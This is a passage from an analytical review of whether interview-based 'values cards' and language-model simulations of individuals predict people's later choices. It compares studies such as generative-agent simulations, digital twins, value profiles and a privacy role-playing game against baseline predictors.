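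Researchers could test the questions by including policies whose status is already clear, such as checking a restaurant's opening hours or watching the road. If participants said they would keep checking opening hours when every restaurant was always open, the questions would be useless. Asking about real changes, where possible, would also help. A manager who has moved to a firm that doesn't monitor email can say what she does now, and her colleagues can confirm it.

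### Choices without a table

Many of the choices that values cards describe don't come as options with attributes. A woman whose friend asks whether to leave her husband has to think up possible answers, and what she listens for determines which ones occur to her. Fitted weights can only describe a choice among options that already exist, but much of the choice happens earlier, as with Edelman's witty remark. Morris and colleagues caution that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has spelled out for them, and that in social choices they may prefer not to know about their own biases.

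A partial solution is to build the variation into the conversation. A researcher could write 40 messages from imaginary friends who want advice, and randomly vary whether each one hints that the friend has already decided, is afraid, or is asking on someone else's behalf. Participants would write replies and, after some of them, say what they had noticed in the message. This would test whether a hint changed the advice and whether the participant knew that it had.

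Written messages still lack much of what people respond to when they talk. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to overlook posture and tone of voice when they explain their reactions to someone, partly because people have few words for these cues. They also expect people to overlook things that fail to happen. For example, a woman may advise her friend to wait because the friend didn't laugh at a joke as she normally would, and later remember only what the friend said.

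## Do interview-based descriptions predict later choices?

If the manager with the Honest Exchange card really watches for phrasings her staff could misread, a colleague who has read the card should be better at predicting what she does in her next feedback meeting than one who hasn't. Nobody seems to have checked this for a values card. Klingefjord and colleagues' trial did not test its 500 participants' cards against later choices. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which researchers give a language model information about someone and ask it to answer as that person would.

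### What a fair test needs

Suppose 200 parents each have a values interview about a child who refuses to do his homework. Two weeks later, they read 20 new situations, such as a daughter who wants to quit piano, and choose one of two responses to each. A language model then predicts each parent's choices from their card. The new situations should resemble the one in the interview, since a card describes only one kind of choice. The delay lets any passing effect of the interview fade and avoids the problem with Re³Culture, where people answered just after ranking their priorities.

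If the model predicts 70% of the choices correctly, that is a good result if parents split evenly on every situation. But if 75% of them agree on each one, the model would have done better by ignoring the cards and always naming the popular response. So the card has to compete with other ways of predicting:

| Rival predictor | What it would mean if the card did better |
|---|---|
| The most popular response | The card contains information about how parents differ |
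| Age, sex, politics and other demographic facts | It adds something to what one could guess from a parent's background |
| PVQ scores | It adds something to general priorities, which are only a modest guide to behaviour |
| Another parent's card for the same question | Its content is specific to this parent |
| An ordinary paragraph from the same interview | Listing what people attend to is a useful way to describe them |

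The test should also include the raw transcript. A card can hardly do better than the transcript, which contains everything the parent said, but the comparison would show how much worse the card does.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a test with some of these features. Each of 132 people made 40 decisions about which patient should get a kidney. A language model saw 20 of a person's decisions and predicted the other 20. The study compared its predictions with those of simple statistical models fitted to the 20 decisions it had seen. This guards against crediting the language model with insight into a person when a simple statistical model would predict equally well.

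### Simulating a thousand people from interviews

In an early study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model asked users open-ended questions, and the researchers scored how well a model could then predict the users' decisions on new cases. The largest study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), used an AI interviewer to talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The interviewer asked for their life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing. Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, completed a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for money. A language model read each person's whole transcript and predicted that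 person's responses.

Two weeks later, participants repeated everything except the interview, and Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy for each person by that person's consistency. If a woman gives the same answer to 80 of 100 questions both times, and the model matches 68 of her original answers, its adjusted score is 68/80, or .85. The average adjusted score in the study was also .85, with the model matching 69% of people's answers and people matching 81% of their own.

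The adjustment is reasonable, but it inflates the scores of weak predictors. If 59 of the woman's answers were the most common ones, a predictor with no information about her could score .74 by always giving the most common answer. Her own consistency also isn't an upper limit on accuracy. Someone who gives her usual answer to yes/no questions 90% of the time will repeat herself only 82% of the time (.9 × .9 + .1 × .1). A model that always gave her usual answer would be right 90% of the time and score 1.10 (.90 / .82).

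In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also reported how often the most common answer was right. Before rescoring, they removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The last column below gives each predictor's gain in accuracy over the most common answer, as a share of the gap between that answer's accuracy and the person's own consistency.

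| Basis of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Divided by the person's consistency | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | .75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | .76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | .87 | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | .92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The interview contains information about the individual that demographic facts do not. Half the distance is a solid result, though it sounds less impressive than 87%. But a model that read a person's answers to the other survey questions instead of the interview did equally well. Survey answers may have an advantage in predicting other survey answers. The two sources also worked better together than separately, so each must contain information that the other lacks.

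Some of this success involved looking up facts. By the researchers' count, the transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences help simulate a survey but are weak evidence that the model understands how the student makes decisions. Participants also gave their answers in the same wave of the study as the interview, so the answers were not later choices. The researchers used the second wave only to measure consistency.

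Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour with AI, after collecting the data but before making the 2026 revisions.

### Predictors that know nothing about the person

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) shows that a consistency-adjusted score can be misleading. It re-examines Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. A language model given a person's earlier answers reached 89.0% of that person's own retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6%. Most of these scores depended on how far a prediction was from the real answer, which favors the average because it is rarely very far from anyone's answer.

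Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from the same dataset to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. A language model acting as each person's "digital twin" answered the same questions. The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's on the answer scale, and separately calculated whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

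| What the twin was based on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | .629 | .00 |
| No information about the person | .734 | .08 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | .748 | .20 |

The two measures can give different results. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, and twins given all the survey answers might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. Order matters more for values cards, because a card is supposed to show how someone differs from others.

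Peng and colleagues also criticise the much higher correlations in the interview study, which Park's group calculated across the questions for each person instead of across people for each question. Like the correlations between adolescents' earlier and later value profiles, these are high partly because most people give similar answers, so a high correlation doesn't show that the model can tell two people apart.

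The revised interview study addresses part of this criticism. When the model had only demographic facts, its answers matched those of a generic simulation 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time. When it also had the interview and other survey answers, its answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73%. This is good evidence that the richer descriptions did more than add a stereotype. But the study used established survey questions, whereas Peng's group tested new situations, which is closer to what a values card has to do.

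### Decisions are harder than opinions

The economic games were the only part of the interview study in which participants' choices could cost them money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based predictions missed people's choices by .28 on average. Predicting the sample's average choice for everybody also missed by .28, and predictions from demographic facts missed by .27. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only .21, so their choices were stable enough to allow better predictions.

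Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and which values they express, but not how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. They also blame the language model, which overestimated how much people cared about maximising their earnings. If so, an accurate description could still lead to wrong predictions because its reader misuses it. A researcher testing values cards could check for this by also having people who know the participants make predictions.

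*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports a test even closer to values. A language model interviewed 46 adults for an hour, asking ten core questions on psychological subjects and several follow-ups to each, and the participants then answered 25 dilemmas. Models that had read the transcripts predicted the answers no better than a model with no information about the person, and no better than always guessing the most popular answer. The same transcripts raised the models' success at identifying participants' personality types from .326 to .543. The researchers audited the transcripts, partly without seeing the answers or predictions, and concluded that the interviews lacked the information about decisions. The study had 1,150 answers, enough to detect a large benefit but possibly not a small one.

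Defenders of values cards could accept this finding, because the interview was about the person in general, whereas a values interview is about one kind of choice. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested a similarly specific conversation. Twenty-one people watched a simulated character pick apples in an orchard shared with others, and explained which behaviour seemed respectful to them. A language model guessed which features they were using, suggested others and asked whether these mattered. The participants then labelled 50 new scenes.

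A model that had read a participant's reflective conversation matched that participant's labels 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model given the participant's examples and explanations but no reflective conversation matched them 59% of the time, as did a small neural network trained on 30 of the participant's own labels. A network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. Participants' ideas of respect differed widely. The researchers found 12 features in the conversations, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same ones.

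This is probably the most encouraging evidence for the idea behind values cards, since a conversation about what someone looks for did better than seven times as many of that person's labels. But several participants changed their definition of respect after the model suggested new features. They labelled the scenes in the same session, so the conversation may have given them some of the rules it seemed to uncover.

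Blair and colleagues got a different result with nine people and dilemmas about self-driving cars. The conversation again raised accuracy, from 53% to 65%, but a network trained on all nine people's labels reached 77%. When people mostly agree, other people's choices can predict a person's choices better than a conversation with that person can.

### What a short description keeps

Even if an interview is informative, a values card might lose the useful part. In a similar test, Park and colleagues had a language model turn each transcript into bullet points that kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the summary kept about 93% of the interview's lead over predicting the most common answer. Peng and colleagues cut their records from about 128,000 characters to 13,000 with almost no effect, though even the full records had added little.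 A values card is much shorter than either summary and covers a single kind of choice.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied shorter descriptions more directly, using people's past ratings, such as whether a comment was hate speech, instead of interviews. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a "value profile", a plain-language description of the values that might explain them. They trained a second model to predict people's ratings from these profiles, then tested it on people not in its training data.

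They measured the information in a profile by how much it reduced the second model's average surprise at the ratings it had to predict:

$$I(\text{profile}) = L(\text{nothing}) - L(\text{profile})$$

Here *L* is the average of log(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the rating the person chose. Suppose the model gives each chosen rating a probability of .50 with no information about the person, .63 with the person's past ratings and .59 with only the profile. With logarithms to base 2, *L* is 1.00, .67 and .76. The past ratings contain .33 bits of usable information and the profile .24, so the profile keeps about 72% of that information.

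In the four datasets large enough for reliable results, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the information. They also contained more information than demographic facts in every dataset that included them, except one about American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Combining profiles with demographic facts usually gave the best predictions. The result is impressive because a person could read a profile and correct it. In one of the four datasets, though, the "raters" are separate values, rights and duties rather than people, so only three are evidence that a profile can describe an individual.

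The researchers also sorted people into a few groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. Eight shared profiles predicted political opinions and judgements of offensive chatbot conversations about as well as a separate profile for each person. If the same held for values cards, a card might predict someone's choices correctly while containing little that was particular to that person.

Sorensen and colleagues note that several values could explain the same ratings and that the model may guess one. A profile that names the wrong value can still predict well until that value conflicts with the one the person actually holds. The researchers did not ask whether people felt well represented by their profiles.

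### Privacy choices in a role-playing game

De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, drew descriptions from behaviour in a game instead of an interview. Ten people in two groups played themselves in a story about phishing and digital privacy for one and a half to two hours. In one scene, a concierge asks for help setting up a secure account, and players decide whether to spend time on him. The players kept diaries of their reasons, and a researcher took notes and led a discussion afterwards. A version of ChatGPT instructed to reason like an anthropologist turned each person's records into a written moral profile.

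A few days later, the players answered ten yes/no questions about new situations, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a café flyer to get a discount. The model predicted 81% of the answers correctly. It predicted 68% without the anthropological material, and 51% without either that material or information about the game.

The delay and the new situations make this a fairer test than most of the other studies. But the 81% figure is based on only 100 answers, so its margin of error is about plus or minus eight points, or more because each person gave ten of the answers. The researchers also do not report how often players gave the most common answer. After an afternoon of simulated scams, most players may have refused most of the risky offers. If they refused eight out of ten, always predicting "no" would have been right 80% of the time.

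One player had worked in law enforcement, presented himself as an expert and often influenced the group's decisions, but left the difficult ones to others. In the questionnaire, he said he would scan the QR code without checking where it came from. The anthropological version predicted six of his ten answers. De Ninno and colleagues conclude that the records had not captured how much he really knew. A values interview could lead to the same mistake about anyone who talks well about a subject.

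### Whether the attention format helps

None of these researchers compared a list of what someone attends to with an ordinary description of the same person. The role-playing study came closest by giving the model different instructions for interpreting the same records. But its best version also had extra documents, and its instructions were to write an ethnographic paragraph, not a list of attentional policies. Better predictions from an interview, or from a summary of one, would not show that values are patterns of attention.

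The test with 200 parents could include this comparison with little extra work. A language model would write a values card and an ordinary paragraph of the same length from each transcript, and another model would predict all 4,000 choices from each format. Suppose the two sets of predictions differ on 800 choices. Each choice has two options, so exactly one prediction is right in each of these cases. If the card is right 460 times and the paragraph 340 times, the card is three percentage points more accurate over all 4,000 choices. If neither format were better, either one would rarely be right on more than about 430 of the 800, though this limit would be somewhat higher because each parent makes 20 choices, which may be related.

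The situations should also include pairs that differ in a single detail. Suppose a father's card lists signs that his child has become curious about a task. In both versions of a situation, his son has copied an essay, but in one he shows no interest in the subject and in the other he keeps asking questions about it. The card implies that the father will respond differently to the two. A paragraph saying that he cares about learning doesn't predict this difference, so an attention-based description should have its clearest advantage on such pairs.

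On other choices, the card might predict less well than an ordinary paragraph even if it is accurate. The paragraph, unlike the card, could mention that the father works nights and has no time for long conversations, which might predict his response better than anything he values. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher could give the predicting model the same short list of practical constraints with both descriptions.
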